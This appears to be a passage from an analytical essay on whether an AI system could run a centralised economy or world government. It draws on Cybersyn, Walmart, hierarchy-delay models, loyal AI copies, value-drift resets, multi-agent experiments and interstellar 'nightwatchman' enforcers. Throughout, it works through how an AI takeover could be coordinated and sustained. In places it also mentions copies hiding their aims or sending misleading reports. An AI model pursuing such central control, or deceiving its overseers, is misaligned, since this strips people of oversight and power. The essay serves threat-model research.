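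An energy official at CORFO said the network let the government coordinate about 200 loyal trucks to counter the effects of the strike. Medina reports that people inside and outside the project agreed that the network helped the government survive until the strike ended on 2 November. All of these sources were on the government's side, and nobody can say what would have happened with telephones alone. But their account is plausible, because a few trucks are much more useful when someone knows where to send them.

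This was closer to real-time command than anything in Beer's plan. People in Santiago read current reports and directed particular trucks without using the statistical software. It worked because a telex arrived in minutes, while a truck took hours to cross a region. The strike also gave local officials a strong reason to report promptly, which they had lacked when reporting a textile mill's energy use.

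After the strike, CORFO's staff used the network to write a daily report on production and transport for the president. Its figures were a few days old, while the previous statistics had taken about six months to arrive.

Truck owners struck again in August 1973, and the government again used the network to find vehicles and open roads. This time, opponents attacked the trucks, buses and trains that were still running, and Medina notes that the network could not prevent the attacks. By mid-month, twenty people had died. A central controller can know exactly what is happening and still be unable to stop it, so an AI system that relied on central enforcement would need loyal forces or machines on the spot as well as good information.

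### Firms that centralised by computer

Some private companies succeeded where governments had not. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe Mrs. Fields Cookies, an American chain whose headquarters wrote a program in the 1980s to run its shops. The program used forecasts of how many customers would pass to instruct each manager when to mix dough and bake, which varieties to push, whether to call in more staff and when to hand out free samples. Debbi Fields, one of the founders, said that a manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan".

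Walmart centralised on a much larger scale. From 1987, it connected its shops by satellite to its headquarters in Bentonville, Arkansas, where staff could see the sales of each item in each shop. By 1991, its computers were generating restocking orders for individual shops and sending sales figures to suppliers. Managers at headquarters decided what each shop would sell and negotiated with the manufacturers.

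In *The People's Republic of Walmart* (2019), Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski point to companies like this as proof that large-scale planning works. The companies do show that a centre can use a great deal of local information if it can measure that information. When a cashier scans an item, the till records exactly what the customer bought and how much money should be in the drawer. A shop manager would therefore find it much harder to report false sales than a Soviet manager would to report cotton that didn't exist.

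But both companies planned inside a market. Mrs. Fields could look up the price of butter and decide whether a recipe was worth making, without calculating how much grain the cows would eat. Walmart could compare the offers of several pickle makers, each of which had worked out its own costs. Both had to pay market rents and wages, so a shop that wasted space or labour showed up as a loss. Customers could also go elsewhere if they disliked what headquarters had chosen.

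Losses can show a company that its plan is wrong. Mrs. Fields lost money in 1988 and closed dozens of shops. Its software could help managers sell more cookies, but the losses showed that some shops should close. Soviet planners had no such test, because a factory that wasted materials still received its allocation the next year, and its customers had to take what it made.

Besides doing the work of Walmart's planners, an AI system that owned everything would therefore have to estimate for itself what every input was worth, detect waste and find some substitute for rivals who try different ideas. Walmart's success provides no evidence about whether the system could get the data for this, because Walmart got most of that information from outside firms.

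### A simulated contest

Some researchers compare plans and markets in simulations because nobody has run a whole modern economy both ways. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) tests three ways of running artificial economies with 150 sectors. In the first, a planner estimates demand, calculates the necessary inputs and sets output. The second is a market of 140 firms that adjust their output as prices change. The third is a market with smoother prices and larger emergency supplies.

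A separate program calculated each economy's loss, a weighted total of eleven problems such as shortages, inequality, pollution and corruption, so a lower loss is better.

| | Planner | Ordinary market | Improved market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss in ten training economies | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Average loss in five further economies | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Demand for essential goods unmet in a fuel shortage | 8% | 78% | 67% |

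The planner won in every economy and with every set of weights. It still won when a search program looked for the combination of cyberattacks, bad data and other problems that would hurt it most. The author ran another hundred economies, and the planner won in all of them.

Fernández Salguero nevertheless warns against reading this as evidence for planning, because the rules favour the planner. The program assigns each firm to a sector at random. With 140 firms and 150 sectors, this should leave about 59 sectors without a firm, and 61 (40.7 per cent) had none in the economy Fernández Salguero examined. No new firm can enter an empty sector, however high its prices rise, but the planner sets output in every sector without first paying for a factory. Simulating a hundred more economies would not correct this, because they would all have the same rule.

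Other rules also help the planner. It knows exactly which inputs each product needs and how much each sector can make, and only its demand estimates contain errors, which are about 3 per cent. The program requires it to meet at least 94 per cent of the demand for essential goods where capacity allows, but gives the markets no rationing or public reserves to do the same. The program also fixes the planner's violations of people's rights at zero, so a search could not find any.

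The simulation includes a test of false reporting, in which users exaggerate their needs by 15 to 140 per cent. An auditor catches 91 per cent of them, and users do not gain by lying. But the auditor has an independent estimate of everyone's true needs that nobody can corrupt. Gosplan had no such estimate, and an AI planner would have to build one from sensors, inspections and records that people might tamper with.

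The most solid result is that the program balanced an economy of 2,600 sectors in less than a hundredth of a second. Fernández Salguero concludes that the difficult questions are about data, incentives and governance, and proposes a fairer contest. In it, firms could enter any sector, planners would have to pay to build factories, and both sides would buy inputs from the same suppliers and learn about demand only from imperfect reports.

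## Whether delegation to copies keeps control in one place

Central planners have relied on other people to carry out their plans. Soviet factory managers hid spare capacity from Gosplan, and Chilean managers sent Cybersyn their figures late. An AI system could give such jobs to copies of itself, which might have no reason to hide capacity or delay reports. Sceptics doubt that the copies would keep acting as a single agent. Even perfectly loyal copies would need time to pass information up through many layers.

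### Why news is old when it reaches the top

Suppose a manager can read ten reports a day and a firm has 100 shops. Working alone, the manager needs ten days to read a report from every shop. Ten assistants could each read ten reports on the first day and hand over their subtotals, which the manager would combine on the second. Eleven people therefore cut the delay from ten days to two. Hiring more assistants helps less and less, because nobody can combine subtotals before others have worked them out. *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing* (Radner 1993) judges organisations by the number of people processing information and the delay between receiving it and acting on it.

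A world government might have eight billion people or machines to coordinate. If each manager handled ten subordinates, the government would need ten layers of management and about 889 million managers. If each handled 1,000, as a fast AI system might, it would need only four layers and about 8 million managers. A report that spent a day at each layer would take ten days to pass through the first hierarchy and four to pass through the second.

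Van Zandt (2002), in *Structure and Returns to Scale of Real-Time Hierarchical Resource Allocation*, gives a more exact model. A hierarchy divides resources among many units, such as shops, whose needs keep changing. Each office combines information about the units below it, receives a budget from the office above, and shares the budget out. By the time an office acts on its information, the age of that information is

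age = μ × (αh + ln n)

Here *h* is the office's layer, counting from the bottom, and *n* is the number of units below it. The faster the managers work, the smaller μ is. The constant α covers work that every layer has to repeat, such as updating forecasts and passing budgets down. The table assumes that μ and α are 1, that each office has ten subordinates, and that information loses 5 per cent of its value in each unit of time.

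| Layer | Units below each office | Age of information | Share of value left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (bottom) | 10 | 3.3 | 84% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 13.2 | 51% |
| 7 | 10 million | 23.1 | 31% |
| 10 (top) | 8 billion | 32.8 | 19% |

Giving each office 1,000 subordinates instead of ten removes layers, but the age of information at the top falls only from 32.8 to 26.8, because the hierarchy still has to combine facts about eight billion units. At the bottom, the age rises from 3.3 to 7.9, because each office now waits for reports on 1,000 units.

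Delay is a reason to delegate even when everyone is loyal. The bottom offices use fresh news to divide small budgets, while the top office uses stale news to divide a large one. The age of that news depends mostly on how fast the managers work. At the top of the ten-layer hierarchy, news is a month old if the unit of time is a day, as it might be for human officials, and half a minute old if the unit is a second. Distance matters much less. Even if every message between layers crossed half the world, ten layers would add only about a second on the way up.

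Van Zandt also asks how large such a hierarchy can grow. If managers cost nothing, another layer always pays, because the existing offices go on making the same decisions and the new one adds a little coordination between them. If managers cost anything at all, the number of units has a ceiling:

n < W^(1/ln b)

*W* is the cost of handling one subordinate divided by the value of coordinating that subordinate with perfectly fresh information, and *b* is the share of its value that information keeps after one unit of time. If *W* is 0.1, the model limits a government to about 30,000 units when *b* is 0.8 and about 3 billion when *b* is 0.9. Managers who worked ten times as fast for the same hourly pay would raise the limit of 30,000 above 10⁸⁹, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The model therefore sets no practical limit on the size of a government managed by fast enough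 copies.

Van Zandt notes, however, that when every firm processes information faster, each firm's surroundings also change faster, which favours smaller and more decentralised firms. A government without rivals would face less of this pressure, but its own machines would speed up the economy it was trying to run.

Van Zandt and Radner (1999), in *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale*, show that delay does not always put large organisations at a disadvantage, because a large one can combine fresh reports about some things with older reports about others. They deliberately leave out incentives and governance, so every manager in their model shares the organisation's goals. Real managers often have other goals, but an AI system's copies might come much closer to that assumption.

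### Copies as loyal managers

Someone who delegates a job (the principal) cannot see everything the person doing it (the agent) does, and the agent may want something else. Economists call this the principal-agent problem. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel imagines that Google replaces its 30,000 middle managers with copies of one AI chief executive. The copies review every change to the company's software, answer every customer and conduct every negotiation. Patel argues that the principal-agent problem would disappear inside such a firm because the copies would all have the same goal.

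Patel imagines the central system repeatedly making specialised copies of itself and absorbing what they learn, through written summaries or direct changes to its own network.

Like Mrs. Fields Cookies, such a firm would still need profits and losses to test its plans. Patel also expects the principal-agent problem between shareholders and managers to get worse, because managers would know almost everything while shareholders would know no more than they do today. In a world government run this way, the public would be in the shareholders' position, and so would any small group of people who thought they were in command.

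Carl Shulman made an earlier and more careful case for loyal copies in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010). He considered emulations, which are detailed software copies of human brains. Each new copy of a saved emulation starts with the same motives and loyalties. Its owners could put copies through psychological tests and staged temptations, monitor the software as it ran, and keep only a version that had proved trustworthy. They could then make any number of workers from that version.

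Shulman took seriously the worry that copies' values would change as their experiences diverged. Shulman proposed letting each copy work for a short time, then deleting it and starting a fresh one from the same saved state, which the copies would have to accept. *Shulman On Superorgs*, a reply on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes Shulman's definition of a superorganism as a group of related emulations "ready to individually sacrifice themselves" for shared aims. Shulman thought such a group could cooperate even without laws to hold it together.

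The computer engineer Wei Dai has suggested how AI systems that begin with different goals could merge. Suppose one AI system controls 60 per cent of the world's computers and wants to build as many solar farms as possible, while another controls 40 per cent and wants to preserve wild land. They could fight, or they could jointly build a successor that gives weight to both goals and hand everything over to it. Each would need a way to verify the successor's goals, because otherwise the other could cheat. People do something faintly similar when they have children, but they can't predict how their values will mix, and they usually hand over their property late in life.

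Merging could also reunite copies whose goals had diverged, but it would not restore the original goals, because the copies would have to compromise. If the copies in Chile wanted something new and had enough power to bargain for it, the AI system would lose a little more of its original goals with each merger.

### Different beliefs and different values

Copies that work in different places learn different things. The copy in Norway might think the cable to Chile is safe to use, while the copy in Chile has seen signs of a fault. They disagree about a fact, so they can exchange their sensor records. If the records don't settle it, they can follow a rule that both accepted in advance, such as giving way to the more cautious copy. The copies may make conflicting choices until the messages arrive, as Witsenhausen's two controllers show, but a working link can resolve this kind of disagreement.

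Value drift is harder to repair. Suppose the copy in Chile has spent ten years keeping the country's hospitals supplied with electricity, and has come to care about those hospitals more than the rest of the system does. The two copies could then agree on every fact about the cable and still want to use it differently. Sending the Chilean copy more facts would not help, and because it would have a reason to exaggerate the fault, the centre could no longer rely on its reports.

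The centre could in principle find out whether two copies disagree because of their beliefs or their aims by giving both the same complete record. If the disagreement disappears, it came from beliefs. But ten years of experience may be too much to hand over, and a copy that wanted to hide its aims could pretend to be persuaded.

Copies can have different aims from the moment they start running if each copy's goals refer to itself. For example, a thousand copies with the same instruction to protect "my substation" would each try to protect a different one. A human emulation would have many such desires, including a desire to stay alive, so Shulman's superorganism needs members who will give them up. An AI system whose goals concerned the state of the world, rather than its own position in it, would avoid this problem.

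Copies can also come into conflict without any change in their values if the centre gives them different targets. For example, a river might have a power station upstream and farmland below. The centre tells one copy to supply as much electricity as possible in winter and another to produce a good harvest. The upstream copy empties the reservoir in January and refills it in summer, when the fields need the water. The harvest fails even though both copies followed their instructions. An office with authority over both could prevent this, but it would be a layer higher and would work from older information. The centre could instead tell both copies to pursue both goals, but each would then need to know much more about the other's work.

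### Returning to the original

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) give the most detailed argument that an AI system could prevent value drift. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions. They do not claim that anyone is likely to build such an institution.

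They first argue that an AI-run institution could store an entire mind and later ask it to judge new cases, whereas human institutions pass on their values through teaching and writing, which lose detail. Digital error correction would protect the stored file. Suppose the file has 8 trillion bits, the institution keeps seven copies of each, and every copy of a bit has a one in a million chance of flipping in a year. Once a year, a program compares the copies and restores any that differ from the majority. An error gets through only if at least four copies of the same bit flip in the same year. If the flips are independent, this would happen somewhere in the file about once every 3.6 billion years.

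Even a perfect copy of an AI system may not keep behaving as intended, because a working system has to learn. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. If engineers could store a system's goals separately from the rest of the system, learning new facts would not change them. But people seem to hold their values as habits and intuitions, and if AI systems do too, some experiences might change their goals.

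Frequent resets would limit the damage from drift. Suppose there are a billion working copies and each has a one in a million chance of drifting in any year, so about 1,000 drift each year. If the institution resets every copy once a year, with the resets spread evenly over the year, about 500 copies are adrift at a typical moment, compared with about one if it resets them daily.

Resets also erase what a copy has learned. After running a power station for a year, a copy may know which turbine sounds wrong in cold weather, knowledge that a fresh copy would lack. The old copy could leave notes, but if its values had changed, the notes might pass on the change. For jobs that need long experience, *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that fresher copies supervise and repeatedly test the experienced one. They might not understand all its decisions, but they could stop it from doing anything catastrophic.

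For difficult decisions, the institution could start several copies of the original, brief each differently and let them debate or vote. Voting works well against random errors. If each copy independently misjudges one decision in ten, a majority vote among three copies is wrong about 2.8 per cent of the time, and among eleven about 0.03 per cent. But voting can't correct an error that all the copies share, like the one in Google's two identical generator controllers in London. If a flaw in the original misleads every copy in one decision in a hundred, the vote is wrong at least 1 per cent of the time, however many copies take part.

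An institution that still had doubts after these measures could keep its AI systems away from experiences that might change them. At the extreme, it could stop philosophical inquiry or technological progress altogether. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution with all these options could practically eliminate internal drift if it wanted to. That seems reasonable for an institution with no rivals and plenty of time. But an AI system still fighting for power could not safely stop learning, and might have to trust copies it had barely tested.

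### The AI system's own alignment problem

All of this assumes that the original has the right goals and that copying preserves them. Nobody has solved the alignment problem, which is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. *AGI and Lock-in* assumes only that people could probably solve it with enough time and effort. An AI system that delegates would face a version of the same problem.

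Exact copies are the easiest case for central control, since they start with the original's goals. But the original may not know how it would behave in situations it has never faced. A copy in charge of an army or a continent might act in ways that copies running a substation never had reason to.

Most copies would probably not be exact. Running the largest model in every substation would waste computing power, so Patel expects the central system to train smaller, specialised versions of itself. Each would be a new AI system whose goals may differ subtly from those of the central system, which would have to check it, much as human engineers have to check each model they train. The central system would face the same problem whenever it improved itself, because the improved version might also have slightly different goals.

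An AI system might be better than people at verifying its successors. It could study its own network closely, run millions of tests and refuse to create any successor it could not verify. But it might not yet have the skills for this checking when it first began to delegate, so its earliest copies could be its least reliable.

### Experiments with small teams

Today's AI agents, which are models that work through a task in steps and use tools, give some evidence about how well copies cooperate. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares single agents with teams of up to four on the same tasks. The instructions, tools and total computing budget stayed the same, and only the model and the way the team communicated changed. The paper covers 180 combinations of model, arrangement and task on four sets of tasks, and 80 more on two other sets.

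Teams did best on financial analysis and worst on planning in the game Minecraft.

| Arrangement | Success in financial analysis | Success in planning | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 35% | 57% | 1.0 |
| Team that never communicates | 55% | 17% | 17.2 |
| Team in which everyone talks to everyone | 61% | 33% | 7.8 |
| Team with a central coordinator | 63% | 28% | 4.4 |
| Coordinator, with some talk between members | 60% | 35% | 5.1 |

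A central coordinator raised success in financial analysis by 81 per cent. The work split naturally, with one agent reading the news, another reading company filings and a third studying the effects on the business. But in planning, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse than one agent. A single agent crafted a wall in Minecraft by looking up the recipe and moving the blocks into place. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the supplies, although neither job needed a separate agent. Messages between the agents used up effort that a single agent would have spent on the task.

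The error factor is an estimate, based on the agents' working records, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. A coordinator kept it to 4.4 by checking results before combining them, compared with 17.2 when nobody checked. The share of tasks that failed rose much less, by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3.

Kim and colleagues found that teams of agents seldom helped once a single agent could do more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. In the 2026 version of their paper, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, this threshold correctly predicted the effect of adding agents in 94 per cent of the cases they checked. They offer it as a practical rule, not a universal law.

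The results show that agents with the same goal can still perform badly as a team. The agents in a planning team were all trying to build the same wall, but they did much worse than one agent alone because the work was poorly divided. A government of copies could make the same mistake on a larger scale by splitting up decisions that belong together.

In other respects, the experiment provides little evidence about a future AI system. The newest models in it were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all more than a year old and well behind the current ones. The teams were tiny, and each split a single agent's budget among its members, whereas a world government could give every copy a full budget. The experiment also measured skill rather than loyalty, and its tasks were too short for any agent to develop aims of its own.

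### Ten thousand agents and one proof

In September 2026, OpenAI set an unreleased model to work on the open Millennium Prize problems, mathematical questions that each carry a prize of a million dollars. About 88 hours later, a group of roughly 10,000 agents working together had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow. They proved that a fluid that starts at rest, under a smooth outside force, can reach unlimited speed in a finite time.

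OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains how the company organised the work. Agents could communicate within their own group but not with other groups. Staff directed the effort from above in several ways:

- They asked some groups to prove that the fluid always flows smoothly and others to prove that it can break down.
- When nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours, staff moved agents from other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution.
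- They encouraged groups to try different approaches, then used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with others.
- They switched the agents to a better-trained version of the model when one became available partway through.

Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes the agents as autonomous but directed by OpenAI's mathematicians.

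The agents sent 2.7 million messages about Navier–Stokes and wrote about 130 billion tokens, or roughly 48,000 tokens per message. If 10,000 agents shared the messages evenly, each sent about one every twenty minutes, and at that pace a signal delay of a fifth of a second would have been negligible. The agents could not all have consulted one another privately, because 10,000 agents form about 50 million pairs, far more than the number of messages.

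This arrangement resembles Van Zandt's hierarchy. People at the top read summaries, moved resources between groups a few times in four days, and left the details to the agents. This is strong evidence that thousands of copies can work productively on one hard problem with only occasional direction. It doesn't show how much the teamwork mattered, because OpenAI did not report what a single agent could have done with the same 130 billion tokens.

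Disunity among agents also does unusually little harm in mathematics. If 9,999 agents had abandoned the task and one had found the proof, the proof would have been just as good, and the proof checker Lean would have confirmed it regardless of the agent's motives. In a government, one bad copy in charge of a dam can flood a valley even if the other 9,999 do their jobs perfectly. No program can check a decision about the dam as Lean checks a proof, because the decision depends on next month's rain and on what people downstream need.

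The groups also did not have to agree. OpenAI deliberately set them to work on opposite answers and could discard whatever failed. A government can try rival policies in different places, but it has to operate both ends of a power cable for the same direction of flow. The equations also stayed the same for 88 hours, while a government's problems change as it works on them.

Four days is also very little time for values to drift. OpenAI switched to a newer model partway through the project without apparent harm, because Lean could check the result whichever version produced it. An AI system trying to preserve its goals for a century would have to replace its copies more carefully.

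### Who holds the original

If resets and votes work, control stays central but moves to the saved version from which the AI system restarts its copies. Copies across the world could make almost every decision themselves, but their goals would come from that version. Anyone who could change it would control all the copies within a day or so, without giving them any orders about specific matters such as dams or cables.

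The saved version would therefore need heavy protection. An attacker who altered it, or an engineer who made a mistake in it, would affect every copy, as the faulty policy change did in Google's cloud. The AI system could keep originals in several places and require most of them to approve any change. This would make sabotage harder but also slow legitimate corrections. If the AI system came to think its first goals were mistaken, the safeguards would make them harder to change.

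Losing communication links would not by itself turn a region's copies into rivals. They could keep restarting from a locally stored original and pursuing the same goals, though they would miss later policy changes. Human empires often lost distant provinces because governors had armies and interests of their own. Copies might command armies without having separate interests, and if so, the premise that local decision-makers cannot keep acting as one is too strong. The premise would hold for an AI system that could not verify its successors, or whose copies had to learn for years without a reset.

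## Control across space

Engineers can repair a broken link between copies of an AI system on Earth, but a copy at another star would wait years for an answer even when all the equipment works. As the distance grows, more kinds of central control fail.

| Distance | Signal time, one way | What a centre on Earth could still do |
|---|---|---|
| To the Moon | 1.3 seconds | Command slow machines directly, and plan and enforce almost as on Earth |
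| To Mars | 3 to 22 minutes | Send daily plans, and stop breaches that take hours or longer |
| To the nearest star | 4.2 years | Set goals for decades ahead, with all enforcement in local hands |
| Across the galaxy | About 100,000 years | Choose the design and goals of whatever it sends |

In the early 1970s, Soviet operators drove two rovers on the Moon by remote control, despite a round-trip signal delay of 2.6 seconds. Faster processes are harder to control remotely. With the gusts from the earlier drone example, even a perfect controller would have a typical error of 1.6 metres from as far away as the Moon and 19 to 51 metres from as far away as Mars.

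NASA lets its Mars rovers make quick decisions themselves because signals from Earth take minutes to arrive. When Perseverance landed in February 2021, a signal took about 11 minutes to reach Earth and the descent took only seven, so the rover was already on the ground when engineers heard that it had entered the atmosphere. Engineers usually send it a plan for a Martian day or more, including which rocks to study and where to drive. The rover photographs the ground ahead and steers around obstacles by itself. If it detects a serious fault, it stops and waits for instructions. About every two years the Sun comes between Earth and Mars, and NASA sends no commands for around two weeks.

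A government on Earth could run a Martian city in a similar way. An essay in The Space Review argues that no single capital could govern across such delays in any ordinary sense, because a habitat cannot pause its life support during a legal dispute. That is a good reason to let the habitat control its own air supply, but less urgent decisions, such as tax rulings, can wait 44 minutes. The same essay suggests that a distant authority could impose an embargo by letting access keys expire, like the expiring data-centre licences, instead of sending ships.

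None of this works at the nearest star, where an order sent in response to an event arrives at least eight and a half years later.

### Torres's argument about war

Torres argued in 2018 that this delay makes settling space dangerous. The philosopher John Danaher sets out the argument in *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), and it runs roughly as follows:

1. Peace among space colonies requires a common authority that can enforce it.
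2. Distance, divergence and new weapons make such an authority impossible.
3. Therefore, if people colonise space, nobody can rule out a catastrophic war.

The first premise comes from the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes. He thought that people without a ruler would fight over scarce goods, out of fear, and to win a reputation for strength.

Distance is the simplest support for the second premise. In Nautilus, Torres asks what use the police would be if they turned up three weeks after a robbery. The star Gliese 581 is 20.4 light-years away, so news of an attack there would reach Earth about 20 years later. Police ships travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would need another 82 years and arrive about a century after the attack.

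Torres also expects colonists to adapt to different planets, redesign their bodies and brains, and develop separate languages and institutions, until some groups can hardly understand one another. A colony that armed itself for defence would then alarm its neighbours, who would arm in turn. Threats of retaliation might not prevent attacks, because a victim among billions of species might not know whom to punish, and a powerful enough first strike might leave no survivors to retaliate.

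Danaher points out that the conclusion is only that war is possible, which is a modest claim. Torres nevertheless recommends that people put off colonising space for as long as they can, based on a rule that favours the choice with the least bad worst outcome.

### Would distant colonies fight?

Danaher doubts the first premise. In Hobbes's account, people start fighting when they compete for the same scarce things and feel threatened by someone nearby. Danaher asks why anyone should care what neighbours 200 light-years away are doing. Colonies that share no resources and seldom communicate have less to fight over, so on this view a crowded Earth is more dangerous than distant colonies.

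The astrophysicist Milan Ćirković reaches a similar conclusion in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*. An invading fleet would have to carry everything it needed between stars, while the defenders could draw on their whole system's industry and destroy whatever the invaders had come to steal. Plunder would also be pointless while other stars were unsettled, and even if people had settled 99 per cent of the galaxy, at least a billion stars would remain. Ćirković also dismisses weapons that could destroy a galaxy, because pulling the Milky Way's stars apart would take tens of millions of years and as much energy as converting more than 3,000 suns entirely into energy.

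Ćirković disputes the second premise, arguing that Torres treats very different distances alike. He considers delays of minutes or hours within the solar system trivial, and he likens delays of years or decades between nearby stars to those in ancient empires, especially if people live much longer. He argues that only delays of millennia or more would have some of the effects Torres describes.

Comparisons with empires understate the difficulty of controlling other star systems. Forethought, a research organisation, cites Kevin Kohler's observation that empires have held together with delays of up to about three months, roughly the time a ship took from England to Australia in the nineteenth century. A signal to the nearest star would take seventeen times as long, and a reply would arrive eight and a half years after the message was sent. Longer lives would make the wait easier to bear, since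 eight and a half years is the same share of a thousand-year life as eight months is of an eighty-year one. But a distant governor's army would grow just as fast during the wait, however long the ruler lived.

Colonies with no reason to fight could still endanger each other. The usual example is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the lowest energy state of space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path, so no defence or retaliation would help. Ćirković calls the idea pure speculation. Jordan Stone takes it more seriously in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025), because even a tiny risk per settlement adds up across many settlements. Suppose 100 billion star systems each have a one in a trillion chance per century of causing such a disaster. The chance that at least one does so is about 10 per cent in a century and 63 per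 cent in a thousand years.

Danaher and Ćirković have good answers to the fear of interstellar conquest. But if physics allows a single colony to destroy all the others, safety still requires something already there that can stop it.

### An enforcer on every ship

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes a way to enforce common rules across space without a central seat of government. Every probe that leaves the solar system would carry a superintelligent AI system, the nightwatchman, which would remain more powerful than anyone in the colony the probe founds. It would enforce a short universal code against seizing others' property, endangering the universe or creating suffering on a vast scale. It would also stop any further probe from leaving without a nightwatchman of its own. The colonists would otherwise govern themselves.

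In this proposal, the centre delegates enforcement to copies. It makes its most important decisions before they depart, so they can act without orders from home. The proposal therefore avoids the assumption in Torres's second premise that an authority has to send its police after the crime.

The nightwatchman has to arrive with the first settlers or before them. If a ship left for the nearest star at half the speed of light, it would arrive in eight and a half years, and a nightwatchman that left more than four and a quarter years later could not get there first at any speed. A ship travelling at 1 per cent of the speed of light would take 425 years, which leaves centuries to overtake it.

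If one failure could destroy everything, the chance that a given nightwatchman ever fails must be far below one in 100 billion. Error correction and resets might prevent drift during the journey and afterwards, but they would also preserve any flaw in the original design.

Using several nightwatchman designs would not clearly help. Suppose each design has a 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw. If every star has the same design, there is a 1 per cent chance that all the nightwatchmen are flawed. If the stars are divided among 100 independent designs, it is almost impossible for all of them to be flawed, but there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one is. A mixture is therefore safer if failures stay local, but more dangerous if a disaster can spread from one star to the rest. Forethought recognises this trade-off, and would probably oppose the scheme without strong guarantees that the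 nightwatchmen would enforce only the narrow code.

### A discovery nobody foresaw

Suppose that physicists in one colony find an easy way to trigger vacuum decay, which the designers of the code had thought impossible. The local nightwatchman bans the experiment and sends a warning to a colony 100 light-years away. Thirty years later, physicists there make the same discovery. Their nightwatchman has to act alone for 70 years, until the warning arrives.

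A shared design works well here because both copies have the same goal and the same evidence, and the goal determines what to do. The outcome is less certain when the code is unclear. If colonists created a new kind of mind, for example, the nightwatchman would have to decide whether the ban on mass suffering covers it. Two copies that had studied different examples might reach opposite conclusions, and each would enforce its own for a century before hearing of the other's. They could instead forbid anything new until they agreed, but a single question and answer would take 200 years.

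Forethought wants the nightwatchmen to accept new rules from legitimate authorities, for instance after a vote. A vote of the whole galaxy, counted near its centre, would take roughly 50,000 years to collect and as long again to announce. The copies would also have to recognise forged updates without asking the supposed sender. Stone's follow-up essay, *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis*, considers sending new moral theories and warnings from a central location, but notes that this would create a dangerous single point of failure. Forethought expects few urgent warnings to be needed, because scientists would probably discover most of the dangers before the ships left. Leaving late would give them more time to do so, but they could still miss some.

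### A rebellion twenty light-years away

Suppose that colonists 20 light-years from Earth disable their nightwatchman. Earth learns of it 20 years later, unless the rebels keep sending reassuring reports. A fleet travelling at half the speed of light takes another 40 years to arrive. By then, if the rebels have doubled their industry every five years, it is about 4,000 times as large as when they rebelled. The fleet would probably lose, given the advantages that Ćirković attributes to defenders.

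Neighbouring colonies could do more than Earth. A colony 5 light-years from the rebels would learn of the rebellion after five years. Rebel ships travelling at half the speed of light would take ten years to arrive, so the local nightwatchman would have five years to prepare. If the ships travelled at 99 per cent of the speed of light, it would have only 18 days. The neighbours might contain the rebellion without instructions from Earth, but this would fail if the rebels had found a weakness in the nightwatchmen's shared design. The rebels could then broadcast how to exploit it, and the method would work against every other copy.

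An authority of this kind has to prevent rebellions because it is unlikely to be able to reverse them. A fixed design can replace communication as long as every copy keeps its local power and its code covers the situations that arise. If either condition fails, repairing the problem requires communication.

### One singleton or many?

According to Bostrom, more than one singleton can exist only if they are too far apart ever to affect one another. Colonies in the same galaxy are close enough to do so, so if they are truly independent, none of them is a singleton. Like-minded colonies, however, could together form one.

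Bostrom considers the ability to solve global coordination problems essential to every singleton, and this gives a practical test. Suppose two colonies both want an empty star that lies between them. If their nightwatchmen follow the same rule, such as giving the star to the nearer colony, neither colony wastes energy on a race, and they don't need to exchange any messages. For this problem, they behave as one agency. If they interpreted the rule differently and raced, they would fail the test, however similar their values were.

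Such coordination is related to acausal trade, in which parties who cannot communicate cooperate because each can predict what the other will do. One reader of *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* thinks the biggest uncertainty in the debate is how far this could make up for vast distances. Copies of one known design are an unusually favourable case, because each can predict the others by examining itself.

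The expansion of the universe will eventually end contact between distant galaxies. According to another comment on the same essay, the Local Group, the cluster of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, will be isolated in 100 to 150 billion years. Identical nightwatchmen in regions that have lost contact would be better described as many singletons with the same values. They would have no common problems left to solve, and a disaster in one region could not reach another.

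### Why distance does not protect people on Earth

A reply from the nearest star would take about eight years to arrive, but a signal between any two people alive today takes a fraction of a second, and this will remain true of nearly everyone for a long time. *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?* (Gottlieb, 2023) cites an estimate that a Martian colony able to feed a million people would take at least a century to build. Forecasts quoted by Stone (2025) put the first interstellar mission at around 2248. Advanced AI could make both happen sooner, but whoever controlled Earth would also control the launch sites.

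The solar system offers enormous resources at communication delays of only a few hours. The possible gain in energy alone is about a billionfold. *How to make the future better* warns that a country or company could use a temporary technological lead to seize these resources and become permanently superior to everyone else. An AI system could do the same without governing other star systems.

The limit at interstellar distance might make such a system more dangerous. If it could not control colonies once they had left, it would have a reason to stop anyone from leaving, or to send a nightwatchman with every ship. People on Earth also could not count on rescue by a colony that had escaped. Colonists twenty light-years away would learn of a takeover on Earth twenty years after it happened. Their ships would take another forty years to arrive at half the speed of light, and the AI system would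 have the defender's advantage.

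## How much coordination a takeover needs

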